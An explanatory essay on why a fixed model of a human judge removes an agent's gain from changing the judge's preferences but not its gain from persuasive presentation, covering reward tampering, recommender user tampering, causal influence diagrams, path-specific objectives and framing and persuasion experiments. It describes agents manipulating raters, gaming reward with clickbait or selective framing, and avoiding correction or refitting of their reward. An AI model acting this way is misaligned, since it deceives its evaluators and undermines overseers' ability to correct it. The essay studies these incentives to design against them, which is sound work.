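# Why an accurate model of a human judge can be persuaded as the human can

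## Scoring an agent with a model of a person

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number, and over many rounds shifts toward the actions that bring the largest total. In a board game, a few lines of code can supply the number. Nobody has a formula for how good a legal summary or a town's bus plan is, so developers often ask someone to look at what the agent produced, or at an account of what it did, and give a rating, which becomes the reward. Developers can use such ratings to train the agent, or they can steer a finished agent by having it choose the available plan with the highest expected rating.

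A *live judge* is a real person whose ratings reward the agent and whose preferences the agent may change. The agent has a reason to change them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for when an agent has an instrumental goal, meaning something worth bringing about only as a means to reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise the reward that the agent observes. A change in what the judge wants can easily meet both conditions. The agent can get the same higher rating by doing better work or by getting the judge to like the kind of work that is easiest for the agent.

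How far this happens already is uncertain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has hypothesized that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to collect more likes. Everitt and colleagues think that if he is right, and the algorithms were meant to serve useful content, present-day systems already tamper with the process that rewards them. They also cite a real case in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated it, and forgot to eat and sleep. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that should be learning whether its user wants rocks or diamonds gets more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction. They leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to do such things.

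One proposed way to keep an agent from influencing the person who scores it is to have a program do the scoring instead. The program is a *modeled judge*, which predicts how a particular person, or people in general, would rate what it is shown. It is also a *fixed model* if the agent's actions cannot change its parameters or starting state. A modeled judge is not fixed if, for example, developers retrain it every month on new ratings from people who live alongside the agent, because the agent's effects on those people will then affect the model.

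### The first proposals

Two researchers put forward versions of this idea in 2012. Paul Christiano published his in April, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). The paper tries to make precise a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which one writes down a procedure for finding out what is good, rather than writing down what is good, and gives the AI the procedure's result as its goal. Christiano did not think he had adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

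In the procedure that *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes, one makes a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The utility function U, which assigns each possible world a value, is whatever the brain comes up with. U is well defined even if no one runs the centuries of reflection. The summary compares U to the number of primes below some enormous bound, which is simple to define and very hard to compute. The AI would have to reason to approximate conclusions about U, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes there are without listing them.

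People disagreed from the start about how much contact the agent should have with this hypothetical person. Christiano announced the proposal on the forum LessWrong in a post titled *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. One commenter there worried that the AI might get the simulated human to settle on a definition that was easy to maximize. Another replied that the simulation should take no input, so that the AI could pursue its result without influencing the people who prepared it. Christiano's own version allowed more contact, since the simulated people could do whatever they liked, including simulating the AI. They could watch it reason about them while they decided on a single number, which the AI would then try to make as high as possible. Another critic objected, in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, that Christiano had formalized only how to hand the problem safely to a group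 of simulated humans, who would still have to solve it.

Christiano's later idea of an approval-directed agent requires far less of the modeled person. In his example, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh's opinion of the action replaces a philosopher's verdict on the whole world, so the overseer can be an ordinary person rather than someone with centuries to think. The drawback is that Arthur will only do things that look good both to him and to Hugh. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh thinks are strong, even if they are weak.

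In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers organizing a system around maximizing the expected value of a function U(w) of worlds, and says it is unclear whether maximizing a function U′(a) of actions would be a satisfactory alternative. Arthur needs only a prediction of Hugh's ratings, which is what most modeled judges in use today provide, and does not have to contain a copy of Hugh. When a reader in a discussion of *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur would differ from an upload of Hugh (a computer emulation of his brain), the reply was that an approval-directed agent does not simulate a person.

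The other 2012 proposal, Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, is closer to the design at issue here because it introduced the fixed model to stop an agent from changing people. Hibbard starts from a circular problem. Learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already has those values. He avoids this circularity by splitting the agent into two stages.

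The first stage learns and does not act. A large number of separate, human-level surrogate agents talk with people, while the first stage collects the record of everything that happens, h₀. It then looks for the computer program q that maximizes

P(h₀ | q) × 4^(−|q|).

The first factor is the probability that q would have produced the record. The second penalizes length by dividing the score by four for every additional bit in the program. The result is a model of the world, including the people in it. Because the record is complete before the computation starts, reporting the model cannot alter the record. Hibbard uses this to prove that the first stage can gain only by finding and reporting the most probable model.

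The second stage acts in the world, and its utility function comes from the modeled people. For a possible future, it gets a rating between 0 and 1 from each model. In Hibbard's first version, the model represented the person as they would be at the end of that future, and the rating covered their recent experience. He rejected this version because it gave the agent a motive to modify people until they were easier to satisfy. In the corrected version, the model represents the person as they were when the agent was created. The agent's later actions can't change that earlier person, so the agent gains nothing by altering the living one. Hibbard also limited the raters to people who existed when the agent was created, which removes the motive to create new humans who are easily pleased. The agent then passes the ratings through a function that rises most steeply at the low end, so that it gains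 more by helping the worst off, and averages the results.

A person from the past cannot live through the future they are asked to rate, so Hibbard connects two copies of the world model, one at the end of the possible future and one at the moment of the agent's creation. The modeled person explores a short stretch of the future through a detailed, interactive rendering in sight and sound, then rates it with a number. Hibbard lists the fact that the person visualizes the future instead of experiencing it first-hand as one of the scheme's weaknesses. He does not prove that the second stage avoids all unintended behavior, but he argues that it would never cause human extinction, since every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum.

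He also wanted the agent to relearn the model and redefine its utility function from time to time, to keep up with people as they changed and with those born later. He conceded that this carried risks. With each update the model stops being fixed in the strict sense, because by then the agent has been acting on the people it models.

The paper won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference. After finding very similar ideas in Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Hibbard (2019) wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that the paper had since been "largely forgotten".

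### Three kinds of modeled judge

Neither 2012 proposal described something anyone could build. Developers and researchers now use much more modest programs as modeled judges, and these programs differ in their inputs.

The commonest is the reward model. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, as Everitt and colleagues note, so developers often train them on human feedback. Typically they show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a neural network to give each response a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B comes out as

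P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Once trained, a reward model takes in a request and one response and returns a single number, the response's score. If response A scores one point more than response B, the model predicts that about 73 percent of raters would choose A. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A reward model usually pools the choices of many raters, so the "person" it predicts is a composite of them.

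A language model prompted to play a person needs no such training run. The user describes the person, perhaps with their age, occupation and some earlier answers or an interview transcript, then adds the thing to rate and asks for a rating, which the model gives in text. If the user can see the probability the model assigns to each possible rating, averaging the ratings weighted by those probabilities gives a finer result than a single reply. This kind of judge can take in nearly anything that can be put into words, including a long argument, and can reply with reasons and questions. Its starting state is the model's parameters plus the description, so an agent that could edit the description could influence the judge without changing the parameters.

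Psychologists and economists build a third kind, the cognitive model. It is a formula with a few adjustable quantities, which the researcher sets so that the formula reproduces a person's past choices. It takes a set of options in numerical form, such as sums of money with their probabilities and delays, and gives the probability that the person picks each option. Suppose the formula has one adjustable quantity, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, and a bet offers even odds of winning $100 or losing $60. If the person weighs losses and gains equally, the bet is worth 50 − 30 = 20, and the model predicts that they will probably accept. If losses weigh double, the bet is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the model predicts that they will probably refuse. The formula cannot take text as input, so someone must first turn the situation into numbers. That person has to decide which level counts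 as zero, and therefore which outcomes count as gains and which as losses.

### Notation, and the objection

In each of these cases, the judge receives a *presentation* of the outcome rather than the outcome itself. A presentation is whatever the judge is shown about an outcome, such as a description, an argument, a selection of facts, or images. A reward model receives text, the cognitive model receives a list of numbers, and Hibbard's modeled person receives a rendering. Most live judges also rely on presentations, as when they rate a bus plan from a page about it long before any bus runs.

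Let w stand for an outcome and m for a presentation of it. Let θ be the judge's preference state, that is, everything about what the judge wants at the moment the presentation begins. A live judge's rating is then J(m; θ). The modeled judge's rating is Ĵ(m; θ₀), where the hat marks a prediction and θ₀ is the preference state before the agent acts. If one leaves aside uncertainty about the state of the world, Hibbard's utility for an outcome w, with n people on the list, becomes

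U(w) = (1/n) × [f(Ĵ₁(m; θ₀)) + … + f(Ĵₙ(m; θ₀))],

where m is the rendering of w, each person has his or her own θ₀, and f is the function that favors the worst off.

In an invented example, a new bus timetable shortens the average wait by four minutes and closes one stop in ten. One page about it opens with the shorter wait and mentions the closures further down, while another opens with a map of the closed stops. Both pages are true and contain the same facts. A resident rates the timetable 0.8 after reading the first page, but would have rated it 0.5 after reading the second instead.

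An agent can get a better score from this resident in two ways. It can change θ so that the same m scores higher, which is the *preference channel*. For example, it could send out notices all winter about the health benefits of walking, until the resident minds a distant stop less and would give 0.7 even when judging from the map. Or it can leave θ alone and pick the m that gets the highest score, here by handing over the first page, which is the *presentation channel*. An argument that changes the resident's mind during reading also belongs to the presentation channel, because θ describes the judge before the reading starts. The extreme cases of this channel are what some writers call siren worlds, futures that look irresistible on inspection and conceal something terrible.

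Replacing J(m; θ) with the fixed model Ĵ(m; θ₀) as the agent's score closes the preference channel, because nothing the agent does to the living person changes θ₀. But it leaves the presentation channel open. If a well-chosen page can sway the person, then the more accurately the model predicts that person's judgments, the more reliably it will rate that page higher.

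## What a fixed model removes: gain from changing the judge's preferences

A fixed model removes the agent's gain from changing the judge's preferences only if the living person's preferences can't affect the agent's score in some other way, which a designer can easily overlook. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) set out a method for checking this, in which the designer draws a causal diagram of everything that matters to the decision and follows its arrows.

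### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, a square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the reward it maximizes, and a circle for anything else that can vary, such as a person's opinion. An arrow means that the first node may causally affect the second, except that an arrow into the square marks something the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop. The diagram contains no numbers, so to calculate anything, one adds a rule for each circle and diamond that gives its value, or the probability of each value, from the nodes that point to it.

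Let X be one of the circles. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, say that the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X when controlling X is a means to reward. Their test is a thought experiment. Take the agent's best decision and keep all its effects, except that X gets the value it would have had under some other decision d. The incentive exists if, for every best decision, some such change makes a difference to the expected reward U:

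E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

They prove that a diagram allows this only if it has a path of arrows running from the decision to X and from X to the reward:

decision → … → X → … → reward.

Both halves of the path are necessary. The 2019 method counted any variable the agent would benefit from controlling, so by that method a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) added the requirement that the agent can affect the variable.

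If the diagram is correct, a missing path rules out the incentive. A path shows only that there may be an incentive, because the numbers could still make X irrelevant. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Paying for predicted clicks

The standard example is a recommender, a program that chooses which posts to show someone, and whose designers reward it for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on next. This gives the path

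posts → later opinions → clicks,

so the program can gain by changing what the user thinks. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, in which case posts that stir up strong feelings would pay. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates opinions in this way as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement.

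The remedy is to train a separate model of the user's original opinions and reward the program for the clicks that this model predicts. The posts still change the user's later opinions, but no arrow now leads from those opinions to the reward. In the earlier notation for judges, the designers have replaced J(m; θ) with Ĵ(m; θ₀), where m is the posts. The arrow from the posts to the predicted clicks remains, so the program is still rewarded for showing people things they like, and for showing them clickbait.

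Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticized this remedy in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and a commenter on their post gave a numerical example. A program picks five posts, each of which links to the next. A user follows a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post only 40 percent of the time, but reading one panda post changes their opinion of pandas so that they follow every panda link afterward. Five panda posts therefore bring an expected 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or about 0.97. A model of the original user predicts a 40 percent chance that the user follows each panda link, however many panda posts came before it.

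| | Five cat posts | Five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 0.97 | 0.66 |

A program that earns reward for real clicks will show pandas. If we keep the panda posts but set the user's opinions to what they would have been after cat posts, the expected clicks fall from 2 to 0.66, so by the definition above there is an incentive to control opinions. A program that earns reward for predicted clicks will show cats, and its reward stays at 0.97 whatever happens to the user's opinions. But the site then gets fewer than half the clicks it could have had, which is a reason to doubt that a company that depends on clicks would adopt the scheme unprompted.

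The scheme also needs a model that predicts the original user. Click records come from people who have already been reading posts, so a model trained on them in the ordinary way would learn that people who read panda posts click on panda posts. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent of one another, or training one on users who each saw a single post. The commenter replied that posts are not independent, and that one post per user leaves very little training data. Recommenders make up for the shortage by pooling clicks from many similar users, but original opinions are hard to tell from influenced ones in pooled data.

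### Rewards the agent cannot influence

A fixed model of a person is not updated after the agent starts work, so any mistakes in it are permanent. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that are still learning what to maximize while they maximize it. In its example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as settling the matter. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. The child would ask the mother even if asking her took away one point under either career, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

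The paper also reports training agents on a small grid version of the problem. In one run, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent learned not to ask. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 points by its own estimate, but −0.1 by the standard the parents would have given it.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen, and let μ range over the ways the world might be. The process is uninfluenceable if the probability it assigns to each reward function R has the form

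P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent's actions enter only through the last factor, as evidence about which world it is in. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals what they both think. The weaker condition that the agent cannot shift the average outcome of the learning isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is to win with that color. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that the other color has to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or for black, but the program will choose the reversal because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

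In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe direct learning as one of two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The reward depends on what the user really wants, which the agent never observes, and the user's ratings and corrections are only evidence of it. The agent then has no use for ratings except as information. This assumes that the ratings affect the world only through the agent's actions and carry no information about how the world works, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the ratings themselves. The designers must also specify in advance how ratings relate to what the user wants, because the agent has no data to learn this from. If their specification doesn't cover ratings that the agent itself has distorted, the agent will misread them. An agent that wants information may also seek it in harmful ways, and Everitt and colleagues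 mention one that forcefully interrogates its user.

The second construction is the counterfactual reward function, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximize whatever goal is in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the goal itself. If the instruction is to maximize the goal that *would have been* there had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. In the general version, the designers choose a cautious policy, and the agent maximizes the reward function that people would have ended up giving it if it had followed that policy. Suppose an agent is initially rewarded for collecting rocks, but its user would change this to diamonds if they met. The cautious policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that it would have been corrected under this policy, so it collects diamonds.

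Unlike a fixed model, which keeps the person as they were at the start, the counterfactual version lets them change as they would have without the agent's interference. But the agent then has to predict a history that never happened. Everitt and colleagues note that it can learn to do this only if people form and revise their goals by the same stable mechanisms in the real and imagined histories. The cautious policy must also leave people alone. If the real user later makes a correction that the imagined user would not have made, the agent may ignore it.

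### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat these proposals as versions of one idea. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent should be rewarded only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To score an action, the designers simulate what follows, but at each step they overwrite the delicate part with a value the action did not influence.

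They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path is always open and gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into the river, which brings no reward itself, and then take the short path. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so the simulation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does. Because barging doesn't clear the short path in the simulation, that path is worth 0 there, and the agent takes the long one for 1.

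A designer could instead have penalized barging. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's result is −1 and the path-specific agent's is still 1. But a penalty requires someone to say which changes are bad and how bad, and the path-specific method is for cases where nobody can, as with changes to political beliefs. The path-specific agent also responds to accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake and then used the short path because the person was no longer on it.

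Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose the value used in the simulation. The designers can work out how the delicate part would have developed under a policy they trust, use a rule for how it tends to develop, or keep it as it was. The counterfactual reward function takes the first option. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks takes the third, which Farquhar and colleagues call a heuristic for cases where designers can record the starting state and expect it to change little. In all three, the value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Beyond a single step, designers cannot measure effects along chosen causal paths from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions about how the world works.

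### Preferences can shift anyway

These constructions all remove the agent's gain from changing the living person's preferences, but the agent may still change them while doing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, that the delicate part be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this sense, since people already live among influences that pull in many directions. But stability could fail if the posts that most interest a user, given what the user already believes, happen to be the ones that would radicalize them.

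They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users by design became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but none stopped it. Even a program that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommendations caused more because they repeatedly showed the same topics to the same people. Because this effect was built into the simulation, the results are not evidence of how quickly real tastes change, but they do show that removing the incentive to change preferences does not guarantee that preferences are preserved. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about myopic recommenders, which can cause systematic, undesirable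 shifts even though they do not plan far enough ahead to gain from manipulating anyone.

Armstrong and Gorman think there is a more fundamental problem than side effects. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. The designers try to remove the incentive by predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons. But watching the mace in use also teaches the player how to fight with one. In all the game's data, the players who overrate the mace are the same ones who have learned to use it, so a model can fit the data perfectly by attributing the purchases to the skill. Restoring the original ranking then doesn't change the prediction, and the game keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

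The researchers who proposed the recommender design agreed that influence can survive as a side effect, and adopted the term "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish an incentive to influence from such side effects. Armstrong and Gorman's objection applies most directly to designs that reset one part of a person's mind and let the rest change. A fixed model of the whole person would restore the skill along with the ranking, but it would also lack everything worthwhile the person would have learned since.

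### Frozen parameters and a moving state

So far "fixed" has meant that the agent cannot change the model's parameters or its starting state. Neither condition keeps the model still while it is judging. A language model that plays a person has the same parameters on its last word as on its first, but each word it produces depends on everything it has read up to then. If a presentation m consists of parts m₁ to mₖ, the model goes through a series of states

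s₀ = θ₀, then sᵢ = g(sᵢ₋₁, mᵢ),

and gives a rating that depends on the final state sₖ. The function g never changes, and s can change a great deal. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar arrangement inside an agent, where a predictive model stays the same while the beliefs it computes change with every observation.

Suppose the agent that wants approval for the new bus timetable faces a fixed model of the resident. Sending the real resident notices about walking all winter would no longer help it. It could instead put the notices at the front of a two-hundred-page report, with the map of closed stops at the end. If the model is faithful, the simulated resident will reach the map with much the same changed attitude that the real one would have had by spring, and the rating may rise from 0.5 toward 0.7. The diagram for this evaluation has the path

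report → simulated resident's values → rating,

which is the recommender's original problem inside the model. This still counts as part of the presentation channel, but what happens to the simulated person is the same as what the preference channel did to the real one. It has happened in practice, when researchers trained an adversary to steer a frozen model of human choices by moving its internal state.

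Developers can reset the model to s₀ after every evaluation. The modeled resident then starts each report in the same state, so the agent can't use one report to make the judge favor the next. The reset has to cover everything that carries over, including any notes or summary of earlier conversations that go into the model's description of the person. It doesn't prevent change within a single evaluation. Limiting the length of a presentation helps with that, but leaves the judge less informed, since some outcomes take a long time to explain. Everitt and colleagues propose predicting clicks for each post as if the user had been offered it individually, which amounts to a reset after every post. That works for posts because each one makes sense without the others, but the pages of a report on a bus network depend on each other, and a judge that forgot each page before reading the next could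 not rate the whole report.

### Refitting the model

A model that stays fixed for years goes out of date, which is why Hibbard wanted to relearn his from time to time, but a new model also picks up the agent's effects on people. Suppose the winter notices did go out, and by spring the real resident would give the timetable 0.7 when judging from the map. A model fitted in the spring starts from there, and the next round of closures will find a more favorable judge. The path

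notices → resident → new ratings → new θ₀ → predicted rating

connects the agent's action to its later reward, so the preference channel is open again. This breaks the rule of Farquhar and colleagues against even indirect dependence on the agent's action. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

How much an agent gains from changing its judge's preferences depends on how it plans. An agent that maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, over a period that includes the next refit, has a reason to influence the people who will supply the data. Designers can instead have the agent evaluate the future with its current reward function, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization. The agent then gains nothing from making next year's judge more lenient. It may still have a reason to prevent the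 refit, because a new reward function would lead it to act against its current one. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an agent that starts with a reward for rocks and anticipates this change avoids the user who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent no longer has this reason if it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its future actions. Such an agent makes no effort to avoid the user, receives the correction and goes on to collect diamonds.

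Even so, the refitted model will reflect any changes in people's preferences that the agent caused by accident, and the agent will then work to satisfy those changed preferences. Developers could keep those changes out only by refitting on people the agent has not affected, which is a practical approximation to the counterfactual reward function. For a recommender, these could be a group of users who receive no recommendations. Such people are much harder to find for an agent that plans a town's buses, because everyone who knows enough about the buses to rate them has been living with the agent's decisions.

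## What a fixed model keeps: gain from presenting outcomes persuasively

Even when θ₀ can't change, the rating Ĵ(m; θ₀) still depends on something the agent chooses, the presentation m. Let M(w) be the set of true presentations of an outcome w that the agent could show the judge. The most reward the agent can get for w is

R(w) = the highest Ĵ(m; θ₀) for any m in M(w),

and an agent that plans well will bring about the outcome with the highest R(w). If the judge gave every presentation in M(w) the same rating, R(w) would depend only on the outcome. A judge's *susceptibility* is the difference between its ratings of two true presentations of the same outcome. The resident who rates the bus timetable 0.8 from one page and 0.5 from the other has a susceptibility of 0.3 for that pair of pages, and so does any model that predicts both ratings correctly.

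### Clickbait under a fixed user model

A recommender rewarded for clicks predicted from users' original opinions can still get more reward by choosing clickbait. Suppose it has one article about a new bus timetable and two possible headlines, "New bus timetable starts Monday" and "Is your stop one of those closing?" Neither headline is false. If the model predicts that 3 percent of users with their original opinions would click on the first and 9 percent on the second, the recommender gets three times as much reward for the second. Most people who click will find that their stop is staying open and get little from the article, but this doesn't affect the reward because they click before they read it.

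The fixed model may even keep rewarding clickbait after real users would have stopped clicking. Real users who have fallen for ten such headlines may ignore the eleventh, so a program rewarded for real clicks over many months can lose reward by overusing them. The user in the model stays as trusting as on the first day. If designers train the model on people who each saw a single post, as Carey and colleagues suggest, those people will not have had time to tire of the site's headlines.

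### Selection, framing and argument

With more room than a headline allows, the agent can choose which true facts to show. A page about the timetable could give the shorter wait, the cost and the start date but leave out the closed stops. Nobody can forbid selection altogether, since any account of a complicated outcome leaves out most of the facts.

The agent can also change how it frames the facts. "Nine stops in ten stay open" and "one stop in ten closes" contain the same information, but a resident may respond to them differently.

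The agent can also add arguments. It might point out that buses with fewer stops run closer to schedule, or that anyone who worries about elderly neighbors should worry most about long waits in the cold. An argument may connect facts the resident already knows to things they already care about, without adding any new fact about the timetable. The agent could also fake evidence, but it can present an outcome persuasively without saying anything false.

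### Experiments on framing

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first program would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the students chose the first.

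Another 155 students read descriptions of the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain program. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation needs no change in what people want. They propose that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For a simple curve of this kind, let a gain of x lives have the value √x and a loss of x lives the value −√x, and take the probabilities at face value:

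| Description | Certain program | Risky program |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 |
| Lives lost | −√400 = −20.0 | ⅔ × −√600 = −16.3 |

The certain program has the higher value in the first row and the lower value in the second. Tversky and Kahneman also assume that people feel losses more strongly than gains, but that would multiply both numbers in the second row by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged. Both rows use the same curve, so θ₀ is constant, and the description changes only the zero point from which gains and losses are measured.

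In the disease problem, neither program is clearly better, so it is hard to say that a frame led anyone into a mistake. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows a clear mistake. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73 percent of people, and together these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better in both outcomes, with a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined odds and amounts to another 86 people, all of them chose the better option.

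The pattern of choices was similar when real money was at stake. An agent that wanted approval for the worse pair could get it from most of these people by presenting the pair as two separate decisions, without hiding any numbers.

Later studies have reproduced the disease result many times, usually with a smaller effect. *Online panels in social science research* reports that among workers on MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, 73.7 percent chose the certain program when the description mentioned lives saved and 41.0 percent when it mentioned deaths, a gap of 33 points compared with 50 in the original. About a quarter of these workers had seen the problem before, but this did not detectably change the effect. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts the typical effect at about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 65 percent and 35 percent choosing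 the certain program. It also cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found nearly the same result.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs, and partly about whether it is really selection. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, points out that the classic descriptions of the certain program are incomplete. One mentions only the 200 people who live, and the other only the 400 who die. Some researchers think people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would be a sensible reason for the certain program to look better in that version. Experimenters have enlarged, eliminated and reversed the effect by changing which halves of the descriptions appear.

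Most earlier studies found no framing effect when both programs had complete descriptions. DeKay repeated a 2024 experiment that had found an effect, this time with 1,697 American adults, who made choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. He reports that the effect persists when the descriptions are complete and mention the same things in both versions. So requiring complete descriptions would probably weaken framing but not eliminate it. An agent doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since it can use whichever description gets the highest rating.

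### Experiments on argument

Framing experiments change a sentence or two, but a capable agent can write at length, answer objections and continue as long as the judge keeps reading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much such dialogue persuades people, using four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

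In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several current AI systems, and participants did not know which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders, instructed to persuade by giving information, raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat did.

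The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The best in every group except the randomly chosen members of the public could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They picked the topics they thought they could argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
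|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not make debaters significantly more persuasive, even though it let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from.

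Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The experiments don't show whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims make it more likely that one will suit the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

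Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An agent that made only true claims would therefore probably lose little persuasive power, as long as it had enough true things to say.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

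When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary politics, but less so for an agent that earns reward from ratings, because a judge who rates a plan right after reading about it gives the agent credit for the full 12.9 points. If developers reset a modeled judge after each evaluation, the effect never has time to fade.

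These numbers don't measure how far the best possible presentation would move someone. Nobody had optimized the AI's messages against these participants, who were also paid volunteers talking to a stranger by text. Some of the 13-point movement may be justified, since people should change their minds when they learn something relevant. One might therefore hope that persuasive presentation would gain nothing with a perfectly rational judge, who would respond to information exactly as much as it deserved.

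### A judge without biases

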